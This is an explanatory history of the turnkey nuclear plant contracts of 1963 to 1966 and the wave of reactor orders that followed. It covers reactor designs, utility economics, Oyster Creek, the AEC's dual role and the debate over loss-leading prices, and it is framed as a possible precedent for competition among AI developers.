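# Turnkey reactor contracts and the 1960s boom in American nuclear orders, as a precedent for competition in commercial AI

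## Reactors, their makers and their buyers in 1962

Between 1963 and 1966, two American manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, sold complete nuclear power plants to utilities at fixed prices. Under these turnkey contracts, the manufacturer designed, built, licensed and tested the whole plant, so that in principle the buyer had only to turn a key. Both companies lost heavily. Utilities still ordered about fifty more reactors in 1966 and 1967, most without a price guarantee and many far larger than any reactor then running, and these plants cost much more than the buyers had expected. The episode is a possible precedent for today's competition among AI developers because large companies priced a new and hazardous technology to win a market before anyone had much experience running it at the size being sold. Much of what happened followed from how reactors worked in 1962 and how utilities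 bought them.

### Two kinds of light-water reactor

A nuclear power plant, like a coal plant, boils water to make steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. The heat comes from fission instead of burning coal. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom and splits it, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones, so the reactor needs a moderator to slow them as well as a coolant to carry off the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its fuel is uranium oxide, enriched so that uranium-235 makes up about 3 percent of the uranium, up from 0.7 percent in natural uranium. The fuel keeps giving off heat after fission stops, and the core can melt without water around it.

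Westinghouse sold the pressurized-water reactor. High pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling, and this hot water passes through a steam generator, where it boils water in a separate loop. The steam from that second loop drives the turbine. General Electric's boiling-water reactor has a single loop, in which water boils inside the reactor and the steam goes straight to the turbine. This is simpler, but it sends steam that has touched the fuel through the turbine. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of nuclear regulation in the 1960s, General Electric drew on government laboratory work showing that this could be done without serious radioactive contamination of the machinery.

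Westinghouse and General Electric had both learned about reactors through government contracts. Westinghouse designed the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1954, and then the one for the first large civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. General Electric had run the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, since the 1940s. Each then sold a modest-sized commercial plant. General Electric's was the 180-megawatt Dresden station near Chicago, and Westinghouse's was the 140-megawatt Yankee station in Massachusetts, which cost 20 percent less than originally estimated.

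### Who built a plant

A utility normally bought a nuclear plant from more than one seller. The vendor, the company that designed and sold the reactor, supplied the nuclear steam supply system, which consisted of the pressure vessel that held the fuel and its pipes, pumps, heat-transfer equipment, controls and safety systems. The turbine and generator formed a separate category, although by the early 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse were the only American companies making them. Everything else, from site preparation to electrical equipment and buildings, was called the "balance of plant".

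The utility hired an architect-engineer for the balance of plant. This firm drew up general specifications, invited bids and did the design work, but Walker notes that it took no responsibility for construction. Other firms, called engineer-constructors, did both design and construction. Either kind of firm might subcontract the containment, the sealed steel or concrete structure around the reactor meant to hold radioactive material after an accident.

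With the work split up like this, no single supplier was responsible for the final bill. If drawings arrived late or the concrete took twice the expected labor, the owner generally paid. The purchase was large and unfamiliar, and few owners were well placed to manage that risk themselves. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history of the industry prepared for the Department of Energy, found that only about a tenth of the utilities with nuclear plants ever acted as their own architect-engineer or construction manager. About half bought just one reactor, so they had no second project on which to use what they had learned.

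### What a utility wanted from a plant

Investor-owned utilities controlled about three-quarters of American generating capacity. Each was usually a monopoly in its own territory, and a state commission set its prices. The commission let the utility charge enough to cover its operating costs, taxes and depreciation, and to earn a permitted return on its rate base, which was the capital invested in plant that served its customers.

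Utilities earned a return on capital but not on operating costs such as fuel. If the permitted return was 6 percent, a utility that put $100 million into a new plant could recover the $100 million from customers over the plant's life and also collect $6 million in the first year for its lenders and shareholders. If it spent $100 million on coal, it recovered only the $100 million. Owning more plant therefore benefited shareholders when the permitted return exceeded the company's cost of raising money, and a nuclear station required more capital per unit of output than a coal station. A commission could limit this incentive by keeping wasteful spending out of the rate base, but a high construction cost still deterred a utility less than it would have deterred a company selling in a competitive market.

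Even so, utility managers were cautious. They had prospered for decades by gradually improving coal, oil and gas plants, mainly by building them bigger, while demand for electricity grew about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade. They met the base load, the minimum demand that persists day and night, by running their largest and most efficient units at full power for long periods, and they turned on small units for the peaks. Vendors and utilities assumed that reactors would serve the base load, because a nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to fuel. Its owner bears the construction cost whether or not the plant runs, and recovers it only by running the plant nearly all the time.

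The usual measure of a plant's cost was capital cost per kilowatt, the cost of building it divided by its electrical capacity. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) puts coal plants of the period at $110 to $160 per kilowatt. The first two large reactors, which Westinghouse sold around the end of 1962, cost their buyers about $180 per kilowatt after a federal subsidy. To compare coal and nuclear plants, a planner converted the capital cost into a yearly charge covering interest, profit, taxes and depreciation, then added the cost of a year's fuel. The table shows this calculation for one kilowatt of capacity running 7,000 hours a year, or 80 percent of the time. Its capital costs are consistent with Montgomery and Quirk's figures, but the 12 percent yearly charge and the fuel prices are illustrative round numbers. The totals exclude staff and maintenance.

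| Per kilowatt of capacity | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $130 | $180 |
| Yearly capital charge at 12 percent | $15.60 | $21.60 |
| Fuel price per kilowatt-hour | 0.25 cents | 0.18 cents |
| Fuel for 7,000 hours | $17.50 | $12.60 |
| Total per year | $33.10 | $34.20 |

The coal plant is cheaper here, but only slightly. If coal costs 0.30 cents per kilowatt-hour, as it might far from the mines, the coal plant's total rises to $36.60 and the reactor is cheaper. If both plants run for only 4,000 hours, the coal plant is cheaper by $3.20, because the reactor has fewer hours in which to save on fuel. Cutting the nuclear price by $10 per kilowatt, or less than 6 percent, lowers the yearly charge by $1.20, which is enough to make the reactor cheaper in the original comparison. A vendor could therefore change a utility's decision with a small price cut, without improving the reactor.

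### Promoter and regulator

No one could build or run a reactor without the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that Congress had created in 1946 mainly to produce nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) explains that Congress considered giving these duties to separate agencies but decided against it because trained people were scarce and the two agencies might have worked at cross-purposes.

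The AEC gave most of its attention to its promotional duty. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and in late 1960 the commissioners estimated that regulatory work took between a sixth and a third of their time. Mazuzan and Walker argue that the AEC could not separate its judgments about safety from its wish to see plants built, but they do not conclude that it was careless. Its staff wrote rules on the best scientific advice they could get, and its officials knew that one bad accident could end the industry.

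Leading members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also pressed the AEC to move faster. The committee, with nine members from each chamber, alone oversaw the agency and by the early 1960s controlled the authorization of its whole budget. In 1956 the committee's Democrats had tried to make the government build six large reactors itself, but the bill failed in the House by only a few votes.

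The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a part-time group of outside experts, shared responsibility for safety review and examined the hazards of each proposed reactor. It took its present form in 1953, but its method came from an earlier committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Reviewers could not learn from failures in the ordinary way, because so few reactors existed and a failure might endanger a city. Instead, they asked the designer to imagine the worst possible accident and show how the plant would prevent it, then tried to think of a worse one that was still plausible.

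A plant's owner needed a construction permit to start building and an operating license to load fuel and run the plant. According to Montgomery and Quirk, the owner usually built under the permit until the design was final, and only then applied for the operating license. Reviewers therefore had to judge the permit application before the design was finished, and by the time they reviewed the operating license, much of the construction money had already been spent.

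### The market in 1962

The industry was still small in 1962. The AEC had been trying to create a commercial reactor industry since 1955 through its Power Reactor Demonstration Program. Private companies paid to build and run small plants, while the agency paid for research and waived its charges for the use of nuclear fuel, which the government still owned. The offer drew five reactor orders in 1955. Montgomery and Quirk count no more than three in any later year through 1962, with none in 1960 and one each in 1961 and 1962.

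Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, record that six large central-station nuclear plants were operating in 1962, and that most were reliable and performed better than expected. The largest produced 255 megawatts, and none could compete with conventional plants on cost.

Size was a large part of the trouble. A small reactor needs a control room, a containment and a full set of safety systems, just as a large one does, but spreads their cost over fewer kilowatts. Engineers calculated that the capital cost per kilowatt would fall considerably in plants of 200 to 400 megawatts and above, but utilities would not risk their own money on that estimate. In 1962 the Joint Committee earmarked $20 million to help design larger plants, and in August the AEC invited proposals for reactors of at least 400 megawatts.

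The White House was less interested; space exploration had become the administration's favored technology. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, hoped to revive support by having the president ask for a study, and Kennedy did so in March 1962 in his *Letter to the Chairman, Atomic Energy Commission*. The resulting report, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), reached him on November 20. In it the agency described light-water reactors as "on the threshold of being competitive" in the parts of the country where fuel cost most, and Seaborg's covering letter gave 1968 as the target date for making them competitive there. The agency also suggested that nuclear plants might make up half of the nation's generating capacity by 2000.

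The claim applied only to places far from cheap coal, such as New England and California, and implied that coal remained the better buy nearly everywhere else. Even so, not everyone believed it. Kennedy released the report without endorsing it, after his advisers told him it read like a promotional document. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the country's largest power companies, thought the AEC had treated nuclear energy as almost an end in itself and had neglected possible improvements in conventional plants. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, wanted the government to stop force-feeding the technology. Walker judges that the agency made its claim of near-competitiveness "with little supporting evidence". It had no large plant to cite, so it relied on estimates of what larger reactors would cost.

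The vendors had the same difficulty, and for them it was urgent. Utilities wanted to see a large reactor running before they ordered one, and none would run until somebody placed an order. Whichever company built the first could show it to every later customer. Nuclear stations also offered the vendors more business than coal stations did. For coal stations, both General Electric and Westinghouse sold turbines, but the boilers came from other companies, mainly Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. For nuclear stations, General Electric and Westinghouse could sell the reactor as well as the turbines, and then make its fuel for decades.

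Westinghouse moved first, signing a contract in December 1962 for the 550-megawatt Connecticut Yankee plant, which was more than twice the size of any reactor in operation. The next month, Southern California Edison announced that it would buy a 375-megawatt Westinghouse unit. General Electric had been preparing for this market since 1953. By 1959 it had 14,000 employees on nuclear projects, more than any other American company, and its chairman had called the atom "the power of the future". But its last reactor sale had been in 1961, for a plant at Bodega Bay on the California coast that faced strong local opposition. When a New Jersey utility asked for bids in 1963 on a large plant at Oyster Creek, General Electric needed the order enough to take a loss on it.

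## The contracts and the orders, 1962 to 1968

At Oyster Creek, General Electric had to beat the price Westinghouse had just set for Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre, in Southern California, which was about $180 per kilowatt after the AEC's subsidy. Gillespie and colleagues report that the agency offered Connecticut Yankee preconstruction research and development worth up to 10 percent of the plant's cost. Coal plants still cost less, at $110 to $160 per kilowatt, and nobody expected either reactor to compete with the fossil-fuel plants in its region.

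Montgomery and Quirk class both sales as turnkey contracts because Westinghouse took responsibility for the whole plant. Walker calls General Electric's later offer at Oyster Creek the first turnkey contract. Oyster Creek was the first reactor that an American utility ordered because it expected the plant to be cheaper than coal.

### Oyster Creek

The buyer was Jersey Central Power and Light, whose parent company, General Public Utilities, also owned utilities near the Pennsylvania coal fields. A reactor therefore had to beat cheap coal power. General Electric bid against Westinghouse and the suppliers of conventional plants. In July 1963 *Time* magazine described the two reactor makers as "knocking heads" and called the contract "almost a must" for General Electric. General Electric won, and General Public Utilities announced the plant on December 12, 1963. *General Public Utilities Announces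 Plans for a Commercial Nuclear Reactor* (Gordon, 2023) quotes President Johnson's response: "the long promised day of economical nuclear power is close at hand."

General Electric took responsibility for the whole plant at a fixed price, including the turbine, buildings and licenses. The company, not the owner, paid if labor cost more than it had assumed or if the AEC's reviewers asked for another safety system. General Electric's nuclear marketing manager said that some utilities wanted to place the construction and financial responsibility with one organization because the technology was so new (quoted in Wise, 2024, *The Old GE, 1886-1986*).

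The price excluded interest during construction and the cost of running the plant. A utility had to raise the money for a plant years before the plant earned anything. If Jersey Central paid $68 million in even installments over four years, borrowing at 5 percent, the interest would come to about $7 million, or $13 per kilowatt. General Electric guaranteed the capital cost and a minimum capacity, but Jersey Central would pay for fuel, staff and repairs, and would have to buy or generate replacement power whenever the reactor was down.

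Walker gives the contract price as $66 million for 515 megawatts. A financial analyst writing in 1964, quoted in *GE BWR's Like Oyster Creek and Vermont Yankee ...* on the blog Atomic Insights, gives $68 million. These prices work out to $128 and $132 per kilowatt, and Montgomery and Quirk use the higher figure. Gordon's price of $76.6 million would make it $149. On any of these figures, a reactor without a direct AEC subsidy now cost no more to build than many coal plants. On the two lower figures, it also cost over a quarter less per kilowatt than Westinghouse's subsidized plants of a year earlier.

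That was enough to reverse coal's usual cost advantage. In the earlier table, cutting the reactor's construction cost from $180 to $130 per kilowatt lowers its total yearly cost from $34.20 to $28.20 per kilowatt, compared with $33.10 for the coal plant. The coal plant's fuel cost would have to fall from 0.25 to 0.18 cents per kilowatt-hour to match the reactor's total.

Jersey Central published its own comparison in February 1964. It projected lower yearly costs for the reactor than for a coal plant on the same site or one at the mouth of a mine in western Pennsylvania. It expected the reactor to produce electricity at 3.79 mills per kilowatt-hour, a mill being a tenth of a cent. According to Gordon, studies of the early demonstration plants had led the utility industry to set a goal of less than 4 mills. Jersey Central also claimed that the reactor could compete with fossil fuel delivered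 to Oyster Creek at less than 20 cents per million British thermal units, a measure of heat. A good coal plant needed about 9,000 of these units to make a kilowatt-hour, so its fuel would cost 1.8 mills per kilowatt-hour at 20 cents. Much of the country paid more than that for coal, although a plant beside a strip mine in New Mexico paid only 12.3 cents per million units in 1964.

The 3.79-mill figure was based on an output of 620 megawatts, about a fifth more than the 515 in the contract. General Electric had designed the plant for the larger output. *Construction of Oyster Creek Nuclear Reactor* gives a guaranteed capacity of 540 megawatts, before subtracting the power the station consumed, and a designed capability of 670. Jersey Central hoped for the extra output, but General Electric had not promised it. The extra output lowered the capital cost per kilowatt-hour by spreading a fixed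 construction cost over more electricity. With a 12 percent charge and 7,000 hours a year, the capital cost comes to 2.3 mills per kilowatt-hour at 515 megawatts and 1.9 mills at 620. Without the extra output, the plant would probably have missed the 4-mill goal.

Few people in government or at the company dwelt on this. The president of General Public Utilities told Seaborg that building fossil-fuel plants on the Eastern seaboard no longer made economic sense, and Seaborg told Johnson that Oyster Creek was an "economic breakthrough". Philip Sporn disputed that judgment before the Joint Committee.

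### Coal fights back

Orders were slow to come at first. Montgomery and Quirk count only two announcements of new nuclear units in 1964. *Some Highlights of 1965 Energy*, a review in *Resources* by the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that during 1964 utilities dropped two reactors they had already planned, one in New York and one in California, while a third was stuck in a dispute over its site.

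Coal companies had also started to cut their prices. When a utility was considering a reactor, they offered it cheaper fuel if it built a coal plant instead, and sometimes lowered the price of coal for plants it already owned. General Electric and Westinghouse were therefore bidding against the coal industry as well as each other.

In 1965 Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, compared a nuclear unit with a coal unit of the same size on the same site and found that the nuclear unit would produce cheaper power. It built the coal unit anyway because it had negotiated lower freight rates on coal for its entire system, which saved more money than the reactor would have. Such a discount was hard for a reactor maker to match because it also lowered costs at existing plants. A believable nuclear bid was therefore useful to a utility in bargaining over coal freight, even if the utility never bought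 a reactor.

Seven utilities announced nuclear plants in 1965, with a combined capacity of more than 4,000 megawatts. Their designers expected them to produce electricity at about 4 to 5 mills per kilowatt-hour. Most were in Illinois, New York and New England, but one was in Florida and another, heavily subsidized, was in Colorado. The largest was an 873-megawatt unit for Consolidated Edison of New York. Early in 1964 the company had dropped plans for a reactor of similar size inside the city, saying that transmission costs would make a more distant site uneconomical and that it preferred hydroelectric power from Labrador. Less than two years later it chose a site well up the Hudson River for the new unit. *Resources* took this as a sign of how close the competition was, and warned that small improvements in coal transport could shift the advantage back to coal.

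### The turnkey plants

Westinghouse had to respond to General Electric's offer, and it also offered fixed prices. Smaller makers, including General Atomics and Allis-Chalmers, offered turnkey contracts at similar prices, but the two large companies made the important sales. Montgomery and Quirk list thirteen turnkey reactors.

| General Electric | Westinghouse |
|---|---|
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | Connecticut Yankee, Connecticut |
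| Dresden 2 and 3, Illinois | San Onofre 1, California |
| Millstone 1, Connecticut | Ginna, New York |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2, Illinois | Robinson 2, South Carolina |
| Monticello, Minnesota | Point Beach 1 and 2, Wisconsin |
| **7 reactors** | **6 reactors** |

Other histories count twelve or fourteen. Gillespie and colleagues count fourteen because they include a contract that capped the price without fixing it. Walker counts twelve, and Wise also refers to a dozen. Both start with Oyster Creek, so they probably leave out Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre, which Westinghouse sold earlier and with AEC money. Those two plants would account for the difference between fourteen and twelve. The counts therefore differ more over what qualifies as a turnkey sale than over which plants the companies built.

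In June 1966 General Electric announced that it would stop selling complete nuclear plants at a firm price in the United States. It would go back to supplying the nuclear steam supply system, and the utility would arrange the rest. The company told shareholders that the turnkey orders had helped get the industry under way but were losing it money. Westinghouse stopped at about the same time without announcing it; Montgomery and Quirk found no formal notice until 1971. They also count one last turnkey order in 1967. Utilities that ordered reactors after that generally had no single contractor responsible for the whole plant and paid whatever it cost to build.

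### An order in coal country

In the same month, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, announced the most influential order of the period, for two General Electric reactors at Browns Ferry, in northern Alabama. The TVA was close to major coalfields, paid well below the national average for its fuel and had made about three-quarters of its electricity from coal in 1965. A reactor that could compete with coal there could presumably do so almost anywhere.

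In its annual report for 1965, the TVA had suggested that coal's cost advantage "has narrowed considerably and may have disappeared", and at the end of that year it said it would invite both coal and nuclear bids for its next large installation. *Fortune* headlined its account of the TVA's choice of nuclear power "An Atomic Bomb in the Land of Coal" and reported that the two fuels had competed on equal terms. Many utility analysts took the decision as proof that nuclear power was commercially viable. It carried particular weight because the TVA, unlike the private utilities, had no shareholders to reward with a larger rate base and so lacked their incentive to prefer expensive plants.

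The TVA based its decision on bids and calculations, however, because nobody had run a comparable reactor. Each unit was to produce 1,065 megawatts, more than twice the contract capacity of Oyster Creek, which was still under construction. According to the American Nuclear Society's history *TVA Prepares to Write Final Nuclear Chapters*, the TVA planned to start the two units in 1970 and 1971 and added a third in 1967. The first unit entered commercial operation in August 1974.

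Wise describes Browns Ferry as a turnkey sale, but Montgomery and Quirk leave it off their list. A turnkey contract is also unlikely because, according to Gillespie and colleagues, the TVA was one of the two utilities most involved in designing and building their own nuclear plants. General Electric probably supplied reactors for Browns Ferry without taking responsibility for the whole plant.

### The rush of orders

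By the end of September 1966, utilities had announced more than 17,000 megawatts of new nuclear capacity for the year. *Resources*, in its review of 1966, put this at more than three times the total for all of 1965. The country then had about 235,000 megawatts of generating capacity of all kinds. Two established boiler makers, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, also shared in the new business, both selling pressurized-water reactors.

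| Year | General Electric | Westinghouse | Babcock & Wilcox | Combustion Engineering | General Atomics | Total reactors | Nuclear share of all capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 17% |
| 1966 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 47% |

General Electric and Westinghouse took 56 of these 75 orders. Utilities bought little more than half as many reactors in 1968 as in 1967, but the nuclear share of power plant orders hardly changed, so they must have cut back on coal, oil and gas plants as well.

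Other counts differ slightly. Montgomery and Quirk's main table has 21 orders in 1966 and 16 in 1968. When they count public announcements instead, they find 23 in 1966 and 27 in 1967, probably because a utility could announce a plant in one year and order its reactor in the next. Estimates of the nuclear share vary more because the sources measure different things. *Resources* puts the figure at 25 percent in 1965 and about half in the first nine months of 1966, using announcements and comparing reactors only with other steam plants. Despite these differences, the pattern is the same: within two years, reactors went from a small part of the market to nearly half of it.

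Most buyers in 1966 and 1967 had no guarantee. Montgomery and Quirk count six turnkey contracts among the 1966 orders and one among the 1967 orders, which leaves about 43 reactors sold on ordinary terms. Gillespie and colleagues count 44 for the year and a half after turnkey sales ended. Sporn called the rush the "great bandwagon market" in 1967, and others adopted the name.

Changes in the electricity business also made reactors easier to sell. Utilities were connecting their systems into power pools, which let several companies share the output of one large plant, or let its owner sell the surplus. In November 1965 a failure in one of these networks blacked out much of the Northeast, and utilities became more eager to hold spare capacity. The Clean Air Act of 1963 drew attention to the smoke from coal plants, and coal was slowly becoming more expensive. Nuclear fuel seemed likely to get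 cheaper. A 1964 law allowed private companies to own it, and utilities negotiated uranium deliveries for the years after 1970 at as little as $4.50 a pound, compared with the government's fixed price of $8.00.

Official forecasts rose with the orders. In 1967 the AEC projected that nuclear capacity would reach 80,000 to 110,000 megawatts by 1980, more than double its 1962 projection.

### Plants larger than any in service

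The reactors that utilities ordered in these years were also getting much bigger, and pricing encouraged this. Wise gives General Electric's turnkey price as $45.6 million for a 300-megawatt plant and $103 million for a 1,000-megawatt plant, or $152 and $103 per kilowatt. A smooth curve through the two prices implies that each doubling in size cut the price per kilowatt by about a fifth. It also puts a 515-megawatt plant at about $66 million, almost exactly what Walker reports for Oyster Creek. So the Oyster Creek price fitted a general schedule, on which the cheapest electricity came from plants of a size that nobody had built.

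Operating experience was limited to much smaller reactors, up to roughly 200 megawatts by Walker's account. Until San Onofre started up in 1967, Dresden was the largest commercial plant General Electric had in service, and Yankee was Westinghouse's largest. Only Consolidated Edison's first unit at Indian Point, with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, was larger, at 255 megawatts. Montgomery and Quirk count ten nuclear units in commercial operation at the end of 1966, with a combined capacity of 992 megawatts, less than the planned output of a single Browns Ferry reactor.

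The vendors scaled up their reactors through what engineers called design by extrapolation. They began with a smaller plant whose behavior they understood, calculated how the vessel, pumps and other components had to change to produce more power, and added generous margins for error. Then they sold the larger design without waiting to see how plants of intermediate size performed. Stronger materials and computer-assisted design helped them do this.

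Both sides already knew the method. General Electric and Westinghouse had used it for coal-fired equipment since the early 1950s, and it had seemed to work as new base-load coal plants more than doubled in size during that decade. But coal plants had a much longer operating record to build on. The Joint Committee, usually eager for faster progress, worried that reactor makers had made a "far greater extrapolation in capacity" than anyone had made in one step with conventional plants. By the late 1960s the coal precedent also looked weaker. A utility executive complained that his company had hoped its huge new coal units would run like the old ones, but they did not.

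Some people inside General Electric had wanted to go slower. Karl Cohen, whom Wise calls the company's most distinguished nuclear expert, advised in 1963 that it should deal with the problems that appeared at each reactor size before moving to the next. Cohen later wrote that early cost comparisons with fossil fuel had been "based more on faith than on fact", since nobody could know the capital cost of a plant until someone had designed and built it. Oyster Creek took almost six years from order to commercial operation. A company following Cohen's advice would have waited for its results before selling an 800-megawatt plant, and then for that plant's results before selling a larger one. It would have reached 1,000 megawatts in the mid-1970s at the earliest, leaving the market to its competitors in the meantime.

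Neither the vendors nor the AEC waited for Oyster Creek to begin commercial operation in 1969 before moving to larger plants. By then the agency had issued construction permits for 38 of them, 28 of which were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. According to Gillespie and colleagues, utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants of both light-water types were running.

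In November 1965 the president of the industry's trade association declared that nuclear power was "a developed, mature industry", but legally it was still experimental. The AEC could issue a commercial license only after finding that a type of reactor had "practical value", which it said it could not do without long operating experience. It therefore kept licensing the new plants as research facilities until Congress changed the law in December 1970. This suited the larger utilities, because a research license spared them the antitrust review that a commercial one required.

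## The view that loss-leading prices misled the buyers

The $66 million price of Oyster Creek was what General Electric would accept for a reactor in December 1963, but many utilities took it as a guide to what a reactor would cost to build. According to a common explanation of the boom, that mistake led them to order dozens of plants without a price guarantee, on budgets that were far too low. On this view, the turnkey plants were loss leaders, sold below cost to win profitable sales later.

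### Sporn's warning and Bupp and Derian's book

Philip Sporn questioned the Oyster Creek price before the boom began. The Joint Committee asked him to assess the project, and *Nuclear Power Economics, Analysis and Comments, 1964* (Sporn 1964) published his answer that October, with comments from the AEC and industry. As Walker summarizes it, Sporn saw no major breakthrough, because the bid reflected conditions that later buyers could not count on. He thought that the two makers had competed unusually hard for this contract and that the projections of the plant's lifetime costs were too optimistic. He also thought that General Electric had extrapolated its price instead of basing it on experience, and was taking a considerable financial risk to get ahead of its rival. Sporn's own company, American Electric Power, burned mostly coal, but Walker thinks he was right about the risk. The committee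 later collected his reports in *Nuclear Power Economics* (1968).

The best-known account is *Light Water: How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved* (1978), by Irvin Bupp, a political scientist who had worked for the AEC, and Jean-Claude Derian, a French official trained in physics and engineering. In a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Light Water*, they find a "systematic confusion of expectation with fact, of hope with reality" throughout the thirty-year effort to develop nuclear power. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a series of posts by a pro-nuclear blogger, includes longer extracts. In one, Bupp and Derian write that for many people the Oyster Creek contract turned the promise of cheap nuclear electricity into reality. In another, the chairman of Britain's electricity generating board tells a 1975 conference that the early technical and economic doubts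 "had been resolved".

Bupp and Derian also thought the industry had settled on one type of reactor too early and enlarged it too quickly. They argued that business and government had managed this process in a way that linked nuclear power with things many citizens distrusted about their societies, and that this distrust was the main reason the industry declined.

The blogger objects that the early enthusiasts promised only that reactors would compete with coal, which is a weaker claim than that electricity would be cheap. A reactor could cost less to run than a coal plant in New Jersey but more than one in West Virginia, where coal was close by. But this is also a reason not to generalize from one contract to the whole country, and Sporn made a similar point.

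Lovins (1978), in *Out of the frying-pan into the PWR*, drew on the book shortly before it was published. He represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, which was campaigning against American reactors. He quoted the book's phrase "mutual intoxication" to describe how American institutions that promoted reactors had persuaded one another, and then their counterparts abroad, that the reactors' merits were proven.

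### How a low price could start a bandwagon

The argument starts with the rivalry between General Electric and Westinghouse. Walker writes that General Electric expected to lose money at Oyster Creek but hoped the plant would stimulate the market. The company's annual report issued in 1967 described turnkey contracts as commitments made "to win customer acceptance" of the technology. Westinghouse then had to come close to General Electric's price or lose orders.

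Utilities then treated the makers' prices as costs. The best evidence is the estimates they gave the AEC, which Montgomery and Quirk compiled. In January 1967, utilities that had ordered turnkey plants in 1966 expected to pay an average of $126 per kilowatt, while those that had ordered plants without a guarantee that year expected to pay $122. If the utilities without a guarantee had suspected that the makers were selling turnkey plants below cost, they should have expected to pay noticeably more. The comparison is imperfect, because some of their plants were larger and so should have been cheaper per kilowatt. But Montgomery and Quirk also conclude that estimates in 1966 and 1967 seem to have come from turnkey price quotations.

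Each order then encouraged the next buyer. In November 1966 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, predicted that the reactors ordered that year would produce electricity for 25 percent less than coal plants. Utilities planned 30 more reactors in the first nine and a half months of 1967, according to Resources' *Atomic Power Plants*. If twenty utilities ordered reactors after starting from the same vendors' prices, their orders provided little more information about costs than one order would have, though another utility might reasonably suppose that twenty teams of engineers had checked those costs.

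The government's figure was no better. The AEC's first published estimate of capital costs, which it commissioned in March 1968, was about $135 per kilowatt for a 1,000-megawatt plant, less than utilities expected by then. The estimate used year-old data and assumed no inflation.

Actual results came too late to correct these estimates. Montgomery and Quirk count 63 reactor orders from 1963 through 1967, but no large plant entered commercial operation in those years. Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre did in 1968. Gillespie and colleagues found that actual construction and operating costs for the earliest commercial plants became available only after utilities had ordered most of the reactors that now exist.

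Even then, the costs reported for turnkey plants were misleading. The owners paid a fixed price, so the costs they reported hardly changed, while General Electric and Westinghouse bore the overruns. In January 1969 the average estimate for turnkey plants ordered in 1966 was $126 per kilowatt, the same as two years earlier, while the estimate for other plants ordered in 1966 had risen from $122 to $141. A utility that looked only at the turnkey plants would have thought that large reactors were being built on budget.

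A white paper from the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, AIER (2026), cites the rate base to explain why the buyers didn't check more carefully. A utility that expected its state commission to let it recover a plant's cost from customers was in effect insured against its own mistakes, so it had less reason to question a vendor's figures. This would not explain the Tennessee Valley Authority's order, since the TVA had no shareholders to protect.

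Buyers pulled back once higher figures appeared. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* reports estimates by Sporn that between 1967 and early 1969 the quoted cost of building an 1,100-megawatt nuclear unit rose by 20 percent, and the cost of its electricity by over 25 percent. Reactors' share of new generating commitments fell from more than half in 1967 to about 15 percent in the first nine months of 1969. This drop is what one would expect if the earlier orders had depended on prices that were too low. It also suggests that utilities paid attention to cost information when they had it.

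### Two bets behind the price

Wise explains that General Electric expected costs to fall because it would build bigger plants and get better at building them, so it was not simply giving reactors away.

The expected saving from size is visible in the company's price list for plants of 300 and 1,000 megawatts. Engineers often describe the relationship between size and price with a scaling exponent, *b*:

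price of large plant ÷ price of small plant = (capacity of large plant ÷ capacity of small plant)^*b*

If the exponent *b* is 1, a plant with twice the capacity costs twice as much, so a larger plant is no cheaper per unit of capacity. The lower the exponent, the greater the saving from building larger. In General Electric's list, the price rises by a factor of 2.26 while capacity rises by a factor of 3.33, so *b* is log 2.26 ÷ log 3.33, or about 0.68. The company forecast that the larger plant would produce electricity for 0.38 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.52 cents for the smaller one.

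An exponent near two-thirds is plausible for some equipment. The surface of a tank grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, so a tank that holds twice as much needs only about 59 percent more wall. But a reactor vessel holds water under high pressure, so its wall must get thicker as it gets wider, and the steel it needs grows roughly in proportion to its volume. Most of the saving from building larger reactors therefore had to come from things like control rooms, engineering and site work.

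The price was very sensitive to this exponent. If the 300-megawatt price was right but the true exponent was 0.9, the larger plant would cost about $135 million to build, or 31 percent more than its list price of $103 million. Nobody could measure the exponent for reactors in 1963 because nobody had built a large reactor.

General Electric relied instead on its experience with turbines. Its first turbine generator, rated at 5 megawatts, had helped produce electricity at more than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while units of 500 megawatts or more were doing so for less than 1 cent in the 1960s. But as well as building larger units, utilities had cut their fuel use over those decades by raising steam temperatures and pressures, as Walker notes. And in 1903 and again in 1919, General Electric's turbine business had run into what Wise calls "dislocations of scale", problems that appear only in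 larger machines.

The other bet was on the learning curve, the fall in unit cost each time the total number built doubles. Shipbuilders in the Second World War had found that costs fell by perhaps 10 to 20 percent with each doubling, mostly because of many small improvements in how people did their jobs. General Electric had seen similar savings in products from refrigerators to jet engines.

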